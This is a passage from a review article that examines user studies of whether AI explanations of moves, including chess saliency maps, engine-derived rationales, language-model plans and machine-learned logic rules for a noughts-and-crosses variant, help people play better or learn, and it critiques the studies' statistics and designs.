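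SARFA removes only one piece at a time, whereas the Shapley scores for chess pieces average over many combinations of pieces. If a second white piece also protected b6, removing the knight might change almost nothing, so the knight would get a low score. SARFA also can't highlight an empty square, even when a puzzle depends on an open line or a free escape square. Like the Shapley method, it gives kings no score.

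### Forty players and fifteen puzzles

The 40 players had Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000, which is roughly the level of a strong club player. Each tried to solve 15 puzzles with an average difficulty rating of 1800. The players saw each puzzle either without a map or with one of the three kinds of map:

| What players saw | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
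| SARFA map | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Map by the method of Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Map by the method of Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

With SARFA maps, players solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than with no map, and were about ten seconds faster. This is the best result for a saliency map in any of the experiments so far. But players solved about 16 points fewer puzzles with Greydanus maps than with no map, and 32 points fewer with Iyer maps. If the improvement is real, the harm probably is too, so a designer can't assume that adding highlights to a chess program is harmless.

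Puri and colleagues describe the harm inconsistently. They write that the Iyer maps are "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", yet in their results, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players with no map and took 25 seconds longer. Swapping the results of the two older maps would not fix this, since players did worse with either one than with no map. In the introduction, they also say that SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25% and cut time by 31% over existing approaches, but neither figure matches any comparison in the results.

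Neither the main text nor the appendix reports a significance test. A gap as large as the one between SARFA and no map would occur by chance less than one time in 200 if each condition produced 150 of the 600 possible answers and all the answers were independent. But the answers are not independent, because stronger players will solve more puzzles. The real uncertainty depends on how the researchers assigned maps to players and puzzles, which they don't report.

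The Elo formula shows why the assignment matters. Under it, a player rated r has a chance of 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)) of beating an opponent rated d. If a puzzle rated 1800 counts as the opponent, a player rated 1600 should solve it 24% of the time and a player rated 2000 should solve it 76% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because puzzle ratings and playing ratings aren't quite on the same scale. The gap between 24% and 76% is about as wide as the full range of results in the study. If each player saw only one kind of map, there were about ten players per group, and a few more strong players in one group could have produced a noticeable part of the difference. Puzzle difficulty could have had a similar effect if some maps appeared mostly with easier puzzles. The stated difficulty is also uncertain, because the main text gives chess.com as the source of the puzzles and the appendix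 gives Lichess, and the two sites rate puzzles separately.

A simple rotation of puzzles across conditions would have dealt with both problems. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026), which tested written advice, divided 30 puzzles into three sets of ten. Each player was given one set in each of three conditions, and the pairing of sets with conditions varied between players so that every puzzle appeared in every condition.

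### How highlights can help or mislead

Puri and colleagues observed that the Greydanus maps often confused players by highlighting several pieces unrelated to the tactic. The Iyer maps highlighted few pieces. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, and the chess study is one of the few in which highlights helped people with their own task rather than a task about the AI. Müller suggests that the highlights helped because the players mainly needed to know where to look, which a saliency map shows.

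This explanation fits players at this level, who already know the common tactics. A player who knows what a trapped piece looks like may only need to be shown where on the board to look. In *Effect of visual attention on the outcome of a chess game*, Sukhorukov, Gostilovich and Phan tracked the eyes of 30 people solving 15 puzzles and found that successful players tended to focus on the critical areas, which gives the explanation some support. However, better players may look there because they already see the tactic, so directing a weaker player's eyes to the same squares might not help them solve the puzzle.

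Highlights also influence people when half of the highlights point to wrong answers. Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026), in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, gave people Sudoku and Minesweeper puzzles with several correct answers. They highlighted about half of the correct cells and an equal number of incorrect ones. People became about 23 percentage points more likely to give one of the highlighted correct answers. The puzzles were easy, and the study measured which correct answer people chose, so it doesn't show that highlights cause mistakes. But in a chess puzzle with only one solution, a player drawn to the wrong pieces can easily miss it.

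The solving times in the chess study fit this account. Players with the Greydanus maps were faster but less accurate than players with no map, perhaps because they settled quickly on a tempting wrong move. Players with the Iyer maps may have spent time looking for a tactic among pieces that weren't involved. Both explanations are guesses, because the study didn't record what players considered.

A correct map can also mislead players if they ignore the pieces it doesn't highlight. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) notes that, in another kind of chess saliency map, pieces without highlights probably still matter to the model. In the invented example above, the white queen scores zero because losing it would hurt every move equally. A player who took the zero to mean that the queen was safe to lose would be badly wrong.

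The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the older maps, which were designed for Atari agents and which Puri and colleagues adapted to chess themselves. A version designed for chess might do better. SARFA is also less impressive outside chess puzzles. Towers and colleagues tested SARFA saliency maps in Ms. Pac-Man and found that the maps didn't help people identify an agent's goal.

### A hint or a lesson

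The chess study measured only aided play. It had no later test without maps, so it can't show whether the players learned anything.

One reason to doubt that they did is that a SARFA map reveals something about the puzzle's answer. Before the map can be made, Stockfish has to find the best move, which is the solution. The map then highlights the pieces that make this move better than the others. A map of a different move in the same position has different highlights. In one example from the paper's appendix, a black pawn on g7 is highlighted for a queen move that protects it, but not for the program's other two top choices.

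Sometimes the highlighting is very informative. In another example, Stockfish sacrifices its queen by capturing on h7. The black king has to take the queen, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h5 because a bishop covers the escape square g6. The map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop. A club player who sees those three pieces highlighted and knows that a winning move exists has only a few ideas to try.

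The map has little practical value for finding good moves, because anyone who can generate it already has the engine's move. The engine alone found the right move in every puzzle, while players with the best maps found it 72% of the time. In a serious game, the rules forbid both the map and the engine. Highlights will probably be useful to chess players only if they teach something that lasts, and Puri and colleagues warn that this kind of explanation may not apply to a different situation.

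An experiment with chess students shows that help during play can reduce learning. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes how Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani gave 216 chess-club members a 12-week training programme. All played against an engine that alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity, without revealing the move. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the two randomly assigned groups differed only in that one also had a button that revealed the best move.

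The group with the button played better during training but improved by only 30% on the final measure of learning, compared with 64% for the group with alerts alone. One of the researchers reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* that the button group also completed 24% fewer training games, and that its requests for help rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. Both groups had coaching and feedback, and no group trained without alerts, so the 64% doesn't measure what the alerts contributed.

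A highlight gives the player more information than an alert but less than a revealed move. An alert signals when to think hard, and a highlight also shows where to look. The chess trial doesn't show whether a highlight's effect on learning is closer to that of an alert or a revealed move.

Müller found that highlights consistently helped people learn to tell apart similar categories of image. In those studies, people saw the highlights as feedback during training and then did better on a later test. The features that distinguish two categories stay the same from one picture to the next, but the important pieces in chess change with every position. The player therefore has to work out a general idea, such as one piece having to defend two things at once, which a saliency map doesn't provide.

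### Testing for learning

An experiment could separate the two explanations by removing the maps and then giving players new puzzles. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) used a suitable design with logic puzzles in which people put six objects in order. The 124 participants first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles for which some of them could buy hints, and finally worked alone again. Each hint revealed the correct place of one object.

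People who had used hints placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute in the final phase, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, and their performance with hints overestimated how well they would do without them. Participants chose whether to use hints, so the hints may not have caused the difference. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave only weak evidence that cheap hints reduced learning (p < .10 in a one-sided test). Still, a study that stopped after the second phase, as the chess study in effect did, could not have tested whether hints reduce learning.

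For chess, the experiment could work like this. Every player first solves a set of puzzles alone. The researchers then randomly assign the players to four groups, which practise on the same puzzles for the same length of time and see the solution after each one:

- **No map:** shows how much players improve from practice and solutions alone.
- **SARFA map before answering:** repeats the condition in which players did best.
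- **SARFA map after answering:** lets players study the highlights without getting a hint.
- **Random highlights before answering:** shows whether any highlights at all make players concentrate harder.

Finally, everyone would solve new puzzles without maps, immediately after practice and again a week later. Some of these puzzles would use the same tactics as the practice puzzles and others different ones. If SARFA maps are only hints, the players who see them before answering will do best in practice but no better than the no-map group on the new puzzles. If players learn from the maps, at least one of the two SARFA groups should do better than the no-map group there.

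Such a study would need far more than 40 players. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two groups requires about 64 players per group, or 256 for four groups. Detecting a 5-point difference would require four times as many.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment or a replication of the original. The study by Puri and colleagues is the only chess experiment in Müller's review. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) tests people after they practice chess, but its explanations are written in words.

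## Chess moves explained in words

Researchers have tested whether chess players learn from explanations in words, but nobody has yet tested this for highlighted pieces. A player who reads that a pawn move forks the king and rook (attacks both at once) learns why the move works and what to look for in other games, as well as which pieces matter, which a highlight could show. But a written explanation can be uninformative or wrong, or give away the next move, so it isn't obvious that words help more than scores.

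### Reasons from an engine's evaluation

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, compared players who practised with an engine's best moves alone and players who also got reasons for those moves. At the time, Stockfish judged a position by combining more than 100 weighted factors, such as how many legal moves each side has, how much danger the king is in, and whether a pawn can safely run to the far end of the board. The Rationale-Generating Algorithm (RGA) turns these factors into sentences:

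1. Take Stockfish's recommended move and the factors in its evaluation.
2. Put the factors on a common scale by comparing each one with its average and spread over 120 random positions.
3. If a chess expert has supplied extra factors, add them to the list.
4. Sort the factors by weight and keep the top few.
5. Turn each of these into a sentence for or against the move.

If a player proposes a move from the worst third of those available, the algorithm uses the factors to write a warning.

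Like reward decomposition, this method splits one number into named factors. Stockfish's evaluation had no factor for checkmate, so Das and Chernova made a second version of the method, RGA+. It adds factors for capturing a piece, giving check and reaching checkmate, and gives them more weight than Stockfish's own.

Sixty people who knew the rules but were not experts took part on three consecutive days, in four randomly assigned groups:

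| Group | Help in practice games |
|---|---|
| None | No help |
| Hints | The best move, highlighted |
| RGA | The best move and a reason from Stockfish's factors |
| RGA+ | The best move and reasons that could also mention captures, checks and checkmate |

Each day, participants played three games without help, three practice games with their group's help, and three more without help. Every game was an endgame that White could win in fewer than five moves. No position appeared twice, so the unaided games measured learning.

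Das and Chernova recorded how often people won, counting a draw or an unfinished game as half a win. They also gave each move a percentile rank:

rank = 100 (k − 1) / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of legal moves and k is the move's rank, counting from the worst. The best move scores 100, and the third-best of 30 moves scores 93.

In the unaided games, the RGA+ group won significantly more often and chose significantly better moves than the group without help. It also won more often than the Hints group, but its moves did not rank significantly higher. The RGA group did no better than the Hints group or the group without help. The Hints group also did no better than the group without help, so seeing about 18 correct moves a day apparently taught people little.

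The comparison between RGA+ and Hints is the most useful because both groups saw the best moves, but only the RGA+ group saw reasons for them. It suggests that the reasons taught people something. People may have mainly learned to notice checkmates, which would explain why they won more often without making better moves on average, since one such move can decide a game.

It's less clear that the engine's evaluation produced the benefit. Das and Chernova conclude that reasons "automatically generated from an AI's internal task model" can teach people, but reasons from Stockfish's evaluation alone (RGA) had no detectable effect. The version that worked (RGA+) included criteria that people had added. It's also uncertain whether those criteria made the difference, because RGA+ did not significantly beat RGA. With about 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

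Participants' ratings of their own improvement differed more between groups than their play did. The RGA+ group rated its improvement higher than the RGA group did on the second and third days, although the two groups' results did not differ significantly. On the first two days, the RGA group also rated its improvement higher than the group without help did, but its games did not show greater improvement.

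### Forks, pins and empty explanations

Das and Chernova had no group that read sentences with no useful information, so they couldn't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of having something to read. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* includes such a group. Its researchers taught people forks and pins. A pin is an attack on a piece that can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it.

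Everyone began with a page that showed an example of each tactic, then practised on up to ten puzzles. After a wrong move, an on-screen assistant recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got a "placebic" explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. A third group also got an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests what a good explanation could do rather than what a program can produce.

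Everyone then had up to five new fork and pin puzzles to solve without help. The score for a puzzle was

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

Each puzzle takes two correct moves, so someone who solves it without a mistake in 30 seconds scores 1/√60, or 0.129. Someone who takes 48 seconds scores 0.102.

| Explanation | People in the test analysis | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
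| Placebic | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test, people who had read actionable explanations did better than people who had read placebic ones (p = .024), but not significantly better than people who had read none. Part of the gap between the two explanation groups may come from the placebic group doing badly, since its average was below that of the group without explanations. The comparison with no explanation matters most for a teacher deciding whether to add explanations to a course, and here it is inconclusive.

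The researchers tested 97 people but analysed only 70. They excluded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people didn't finish, took more than five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. In each of the three groups, 56–57% of attempts remained, so actionable explanations don't seem to have helped people complete more puzzles. They may have made the successful attempts faster or more accurate, but it's unclear which because the score combines speed with the number of moves.

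### Why satisfaction is not enough

After the test, 96 people rated how satisfied they were with the practice and with the assistant, and how much its explanations had helped. None of these ratings differed significantly between groups (p = .504, .851 and .213). The researchers had expected people to prefer any explanation to none, but found no sign of this. They suspect the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

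If the researchers had collected only these ratings, they would have had no reason to choose a useful explanation over an empty one.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that people were equally satisfied, though. The same team tested this directly outside games in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing their public pension. A placebic explanation only repeated that the correct age would bring the most money. An actionable one might say that someone with a long life ahead should claim later, because the monthly payments will be larger.

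On new cases without help, people's choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years if they had read actionable explanations, 3.05 years if they had read placebic ones, and 2.87 years if they had read none. Errors differed significantly between the actionable and placebic groups (p = .0025), but not between the actionable group and the group without explanations (p = .073). Those last two groups did differ significantly in the bonuses they earned for accuracy (p = .036). The two groups that read explanations were about equally satisfied with the assistant, as the data ruled out an average difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048).

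People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39). But people gave these ratings after the test, so they may have been judging how well they had just done.

### Plans written by people and by a language model

Das and Chernova's method needs an engine whose evaluation has named parts. Stockfish now uses a neural network instead, so researchers have recently turned to language models to write explanations. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* tests whether a language model can describe an engine's plan well enough for someone else to follow it.

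For each puzzle, Stockfish builds a small tree of moves, with its own best move at each of the player's turns and the opponent's three strongest replies. A language model then turns the tree into a short text. It might write that White should give up the queen for a knight, because if Black recaptures, a knight fork wins the queen back.

To score a player, the researchers have Stockfish evaluate the final position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and convert this into a chance of winning:

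score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An even position scores 0.50, and a two-pawn advantage scores 0.68. The researchers also test whether the player can handle more than one reply. At each of the opponent's turns, they look at the player's answers to the three strongest replies and continue with the reply the player handled worst. Someone who has only memorised the expected line will do badly.

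Thirty students solved puzzles from a children's chess book with no text, with the book's own solution or with a text by o3, an OpenAI model from 2025:

| Text on screen | Score against the expected reply | Score against the reply handled worst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
| Written by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Perfect play | 0.722 | 0.722 |

Both o3's text and the book's solution helped. Against the expected reply, o3's text closed a little over half the gap between the students' own play and perfect play. Against the reply that students handled worst, it closed about a quarter, and the book's solution did slightly better. The differences between the two texts are small compared with the differences between students, so neither is clearly better.

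The researchers also had o3 solve the puzzles. It did better on both measures with its own text than with the book's, and with its own text it played perfectly against the expected reply. A researcher who tested the generated text on a language model instead of students would therefore have overestimated the text's value. Errors in the text may also affect language models less than people. One of o3's texts included advice to take a pawn that was actually a knight, and a participant complained about made-up details of this kind.

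The text stayed on screen throughout, so the experiment tested how students played with help. Much of the benefit may come from the moves in the texts, but no group of students saw the moves without the prose. The researchers did make this comparison with models as players, on 100 other puzzles. There, o3 scored 0.622 without help, 0.813 with a text based on the tree, and 0.851 with the tree itself. The text summarized the moves conveniently but had no measurable benefit beyond them.

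When o3 got only the names of the relevant ideas, such as "fork", it scored 0.611, no better than without help. A weaker model improved from 0.195 to 0.320 with the same names, but gained far more from the moves. A player who has learned to see forks can use them in thousands of positions, not just the one puzzle that the moves solve, but a test on the same puzzle can't measure that benefit.

### Ideas that hold in other positions

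Language models can now recommend very good chess moves and explain them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a system that connects a chess network to a small language model. QUEEN plays at about 2697 on the rating scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730.

QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its play. In 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, but the whole line of play it gave was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time. A language model judge rated its use of chess ideas 2.76 out of 5. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that QUEEN picks up errors from its own explanations, because each round of training uses explanations from the round before, including any tactics that aren't on the board. They evaluated the explanations with chess engines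 and the language model judge, so the results don't show whether players can learn from them.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, devised a stricter test of the ideas in an explanation. They take a position in which one move keeps an advantage and another loses it, and have Stockfish play on after each move. They then give a language model four positions that followed the good move and four that followed the weaker one. The model has to name an idea that is true of the first four positions and false of the others, and write it as a short program that returns true or false for any board.

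The program then faces 24 new positions in three groups of eight:

- Good positions, which come from the better move and keep the advantage.
- Bad positions, which come from the weaker move.
- Near misses, which start with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. They often look very much like the good positions.

An idea's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The idea "Black has a pawn on d6" correctly separated the example positions, but it failed on a near miss where the pawn was still on d6 and the advantage had gone. The pawn's location was a side effect of the moves, not the reason one side stood better.

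When Press and Golubev asked strong language models directly, most of the models' ideas were of this kind. One idea from Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, was that White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. This fitted all the examples but was also true of every near miss, so it scored zero. Fable 5 averaged 3.1% over 100 starting positions. Some direct answers were much better. One idea from Opus 5, another Anthropic model, was that White had a pawn on the fifth rank or beyond and Black had no bishop or knight in White's half of the board, and it scored 87.5%.

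### Searching for better ideas

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the language model build up a collection of ideas before it explains any particular move. It uses 200,000 positions from strong players' games, half of them clearly good for the player to move and half clearly bad. The model goes through this loop 100 times:

1. It proposes an idea as a program, with a name and a one-sentence description.
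2. The software runs the program on the positions and calculates the gap, which is the share of winning positions where the idea is true minus the share of losing positions where it is true.
3. If the gap is one percentage point or less, the software rejects the idea.
4. If more than 70% of the winning positions that fit the new idea also fit one already in the collection, the software keeps only the idea with the larger gap.
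5. The model sees the result. After a rejection, it also sees some of the positions that caused the problem, and then it tries again.

One accepted idea was that the player to move is ahead in material. This was true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 points. A rejected idea called "Material-rebalancing tactical shot" was true in 4.3% of the winning positions and 6.1% of the losing ones, a gap of −1.8 points, so it was a slightly better sign of losing than of winning. The software sent back three losing positions where the program had returned true, along with the lines of code that produced that result.

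To explain a move, BinProp checks how well each idea in the collection fits the eight example positions. It multiplies this fit by the idea's gap and picks the three ideas with the highest results. With this method, Fable 5's average score rose from 3.1% to 29.6%, the highest of the eight models tested.

The scale makes 29.6% hard to interpret. A program that answered at random would average about 35%, because it would usually get two or three out of eight right in its worst group. Real ideas can do worse because they tend to give the same answer for similar boards, so an idea that fails on one near miss often fails on all eight. The average therefore mixes ideas that score zero with others that score well, and doesn't mean that each idea was right 30% of the time.

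Press and Golubev's follow-up tests suggest that checking the ideas against the example positions matters more than the feedback in the loop. When they skipped this check and picked the ideas with the largest gaps, GLM-5.2's score fell from 23.4% to 1.2%. Choosing at random among the ideas that passed the check worked about as well as BinProp's ranking. In shorter runs, Fable 5 and two other strong models did better when they proposed ideas without seeing feedback, although each result comes from a single run.

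Press and Golubev had Fable 5 write plans using a version of the method from *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, and the ideas in those plans also scored low on the test, at 2.4%. Yet plans of this kind clearly helped students in the puzzles they described. The two results are compatible because a list of good moves can be very useful in one position and contain nothing that applies to the next.

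### What players can do with the ideas

Fifteen titled players, none of them grandmasters, compared explanations from BinProp with ones from direct questioning. For each choice, they saw two positions and picked the text that better explained why one was better for White or Black. They preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

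Even a clear preference would not show that anyone had learned from the explanations, because the study did not have the masters play games or solve puzzles afterwards. Masters may also prefer explanations that beginners can't use.

Some of the best ideas would be hard for a person to apply during a game. The largest early improvement in Fable 5's score came from an idea called "Positional edge at level material". It combines piece mobility, pressure on the enemy king, passed pawns, open files for the rooks, the safety of the player's own king and possession of both bishops, and it requires that none of the player's pieces is loose. A computer can check all this in a couple of milliseconds, but a club player would have to weigh it up at every move. Press and Golubev also score the program, not the sentences that a language model later writes about it, so a high score doesn't guarantee a clear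 explanation.

In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) use simpler rules. They write a fork as a rule in formal logic: make a move after which the moved piece attacks two enemy pieces. Their software learned its own rules like this from 1,297 moves by beginners. They tested only whether the learned rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, and the rules did so by one of two measures. A rule that imitates beginners may also repeat their mistakes. Krishnan and colleagues leave for future work whether people understand such rules and play better with them.

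## A game equivalent to noughts and crosses: rules that helped and rules that harmed

Testing whether people can learn rules from a program is hard in chess, because the useful rules are complicated and have many exceptions. Ai and colleagues used a much smaller game. They had a program learn a winning strategy as a set of logical rules, explained those rules to some players, and then tested everyone without the explanations. Explaining the rules made players better at finding wins in two moves and worse at finding wins in three, and made no detectable difference for wins in one.

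### Hiding a familiar game

The team first ran trials using noughts and crosses itself, with students at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and people recruited online. They found no consistent effect. Most participants already played reasonably well, which left little room for improvement, and the information seemed to overwhelm the schoolchildren.

They therefore designed the Island Game. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory holds one or more resources. Two players take turns claiming territories. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

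This game is noughts and crosses with a different layout. Each row of the ordinary board becomes an island, and the three columns and two diagonals become five resources. The centre square holds three resources, each corner holds two, and each remaining square holds one. Every winning line in one game has an exact counterpart in the other, so the best moves are the same.

Unlike three winning squares in noughts and crosses, three territories that share a resource don't have to lie in a straight line. Someone who realises that the two games are equivalent can still use everything they know about noughts and crosses. But psychologists have found that people mostly notice such equivalences when two problems look alike, and these two games look different.

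### Rules for winning in one, two and three moves

The program, MIPlain, uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that finds logical rules fitting all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It plays noughts and crosses against an opponent that never makes a mistake. Moves that lead to a win are positive examples, and moves that give up a win are negative ones.

Ai and colleagues gave MIPlain three building blocks, which were the legal moves, a test for whether a player has won, and a count of pairs. A pair is a line with two of one player's marks and an empty third square. They also supplied four rule templates. One kind of template has the form "make a move after which some condition is true", and MIPlain finds the condition. It first learns to win in one move, then reuses what it has learned for longer wins. If several rules fit, it chooses one that takes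 less computation to apply.

In plain English, the rules are:

- **Win in one:** make a move that completes a line.
- **Win in two:** make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.
- **Win in three:** make a move that gives you one pair. After your opponent blocks it, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none.

In this position, X is to move and can win in three:

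```
X | O | .
. | . | .
. | . | .
```

X takes the centre, which makes a pair on the diagonal, and O has to block at bottom right:

```
X | O | .
. | X | .
. | . | O
```

X now takes middle left. This makes one pair in the left column and another in the middle row. O has no pair, so O can't win on its next move and can block only one of X's pairs. X then completes the other.

A player who remembers to make two pairs but forgets to count O's pairs can lose from a winning position. Suppose X starts at bottom right instead, which also makes one pair. O blocks in the centre and now has a pair in the middle column. X can still make two pairs by taking bottom left, but O then completes the middle column and wins.

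The researchers gave MIPlain the idea of a pair instead of having the program learn it. They also taught the idea to every participant, so the people who learned without explanations had a good start too.

### The experiment

After learning the game and the idea of a pair, everyone took a pre-test of 15 positions, choosing what they thought was the best move in each. During training, both groups saw example positions and the correct answers. One group also got explanations based on MIPlain's rules. For a win in two, these included the board after the right move, the names of the two resources that now formed pairs, and a note that the opponent had no pairs. For a wrong move, the explanation might be only that the move made too few pairs.

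Everyone then took a post-test of 15 positions without explanations. These were rotated or mirrored versions of the pre-test positions, so they looked new but had the same structure. Both groups had the advantage of having seen these structures before, so the comparison between them is fair, but the test doesn't show how well people would handle a different kind of position.

Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The main analysis covers the 58 people, 29 in each group, whose pre-test scores were close to the average. Ai and colleagues left out the others because some were too good to improve much and some may have struggled with the interface.

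| Positions | Result for the group with explanations | p |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one | No better than the self-taught group | not significant |
| Win in two | Better than the self-taught group | .028 |
| Win in three | Worse after the explanations | .005 |

The two groups had performed about equally on each type of position in the pre-test. For wins in three, the paper doesn't make clear whether the p-value compares the explained group with its own earlier results or with the self-taught group. The abstract reports significantly worse performance than with unaided learning, which suggests the comparison is with the self-taught group.

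The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Testing three types of position gives three chances of finding a difference by luck. A simple correction for this lowers the threshold for significance from .05 to about .017. The harm is still significant at that threshold, but the benefit is not.

A second sample, of thirteen students at the University of Bamberg, adds little evidence because the analysis compares only seven students who had explanations with two who did not.

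Thirty of the online participants and all 13 students also described their strategies in writing. People who gave good descriptions of wins in one or two moves tended to have chosen the right moves. Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved the descriptions of wins in two moves. Among the students, 9 of 23 answers were good with explanations and 1 of 9 without. Among the online participants, 2 of 37 were good with explanations and 1 of 33 without, which is almost no difference.

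### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if it is small enough to learn and makes finding a move easier.

Their first limit concerns the size of the rule. MIPlain writes its rules as clauses, each of which states that something is true if certain conditions hold. The limit is

B = mⁿ p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of templates, p is the number of building blocks, j is the largest number of conditions in a clause, and n is the number of clauses that people can take in. For the Island Game, m is 4, and Ai and colleagues set p and j to 2. A single clause can then take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms, and a set of n clauses can take 32ⁿ. They estimated n from the written descriptions of wins in three:

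| | Clauses | Possible sets of clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for online participants | 2 | 1,024 |
| Limit for students | 4 | 1,048,576 |
| Rule for a win in three | 7 | about 34 billion |

The rule for a win in three has seven clauses when written out in full, including those reused from the rule for a win in two. It is well over both limits, so the theory predicts harm.

The second limit concerns the mental work of applying a rule. The cost of a step is roughly the number of symbols needed to write it down, and the cost of a rule is the total for all the steps on the way to an answer:

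Cog(P, q) = Σ C(t)

P is the rule, q is the position to solve, and C(t) is the effort required for step t. If the steps together take at least as much effort as a basic solution without shortcuts, the theory predicts no benefit from the rule.

A simplified calculation shows how a rule can shorten the check for a possible win in two. A board can be written as ten symbols, one for its name and nine for its squares. A player who knows the rule counts pairs for X and then for O. Each count takes 13 symbols (a name, a board, a player and a number), so the two counts take 26. A player without the rule has to consider each of O's four possible replies. For each one, O's move takes 21 symbols, X's answer takes 21, and checking whether X has won takes 11. The total is 4 × 53 = 212 symbols, even if X finds the right answer every time without trying others first.

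The rule offers no such saving for a win in one. A player following it looks for a move that completes a line, as a player without the rule would. The theory therefore predicts no benefit, which fits the result.

### How well the data support the two limits

The idea is sensible, but the experiment tests it only weakly. It has three rules, one for each outcome the theory needs to explain. Wins in three differ from wins in two in the number of clauses, but also in how far ahead a player has to look and how difficult the positions are, so many theories would fit the three results.

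The first limit is also partly circular. Ai and colleagues used people's descriptions of wins in three to estimate how many clauses people could take in, and then used this estimate to explain why the rule for wins in three caused harm. An independent test would estimate the limit in one game and use it to predict the results in another. The estimate may also be too low, because the team preferred to ask people about moves they had got wrong or hesitated over, and because people can know how to do something they can't describe well.

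The number of possible rules may also be the wrong measure. A program has to search through the possibilities to find a rule, but the people in the explained group were shown the rule. Ai and colleagues assume that people still do a similar search when they try to understand an explanation. If people don't, the length of the rule or the number of things to remember may matter more than the 34 billion alternatives.

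The evidence for the second limit is mainly that the experiment found no effect on wins in one. With 29 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Wins in one are also the easiest positions, so people may not have needed help with them.

In a later doctoral thesis, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, Ai describes the theoretical work as preliminary, which seems right. The finding that the same kind of explanation can help with one task and harm another doesn't depend on the theoretical work.

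### Other explanations for the harm

Fatigue is one possible cause, because the explained group had more to read in a session that could last an hour. But general tiredness should have lowered their scores on the other positions too, and they did better than the self-taught group on wins in two moves. Tiredness could still have contributed if it built up during training and the hardest lessons came last.

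The wording is a more serious alternative explanation. The researchers adjusted the translation of the rules by hand, and the text for wins in three was terse. In the templates reprinted in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, the text for a right move describes one pair, the opponent's block, and then two pairs, but for a wrong first move the text is only that there were not enough pairs. In the example above, starting at bottom right does make a pair, but it fails because O's block makes one too. A learner who read only that there were not enough pairs would have to work that out alone.

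*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* also contains a clearer version of the same rule, which explains that the opponent will block the first pair and can then block only one of the next two. The researchers wrote it as a reference answer for language models grading explanations, and did not test it on people in that study. If it had helped players of the Island Game, that would have shown that the problem was the wording and not the complexity of the strategy.

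Reading may also have left people less time to think for themselves. The self-taught group saw the correct answers and could look for their own patterns, while the explained group was trying to follow someone else's. A control group that read equally long but uninformative text, as in one of the chess experiments, would have helped test this.

These results are uncertain because the samples were small. The harm is unlikely to be pure chance, but it was found in 29 people with average pre-test scores, so it may not hold for beginners who found the game very hard or for people who were already good at it.

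The cause of the benefit is similarly unclear. The explanations for wins in two moves combined sentences with pictures of the resulting boards and comparisons with wrong moves. Any of these might have produced most of the benefit, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the combination than for verbal rules alone.

### Teaching the parts in order

If people can't take in seven clauses at once, a teacher could try introducing them in smaller pieces. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether the order of lessons matters. They switched from games to merge sort, which sorts items by repeatedly merging short sorted lists into longer ones until only one list is left.

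Participants compared the weights of fruits on a balance scale, two at a time. In one lesson they merged two rows of fruit already in order, and in the other they sorted a jumbled row. Half learned merging first and half learned sorting first. Within each half, some also saw explanations of merging based on rules a program had learned. Everyone took the sorting test last.

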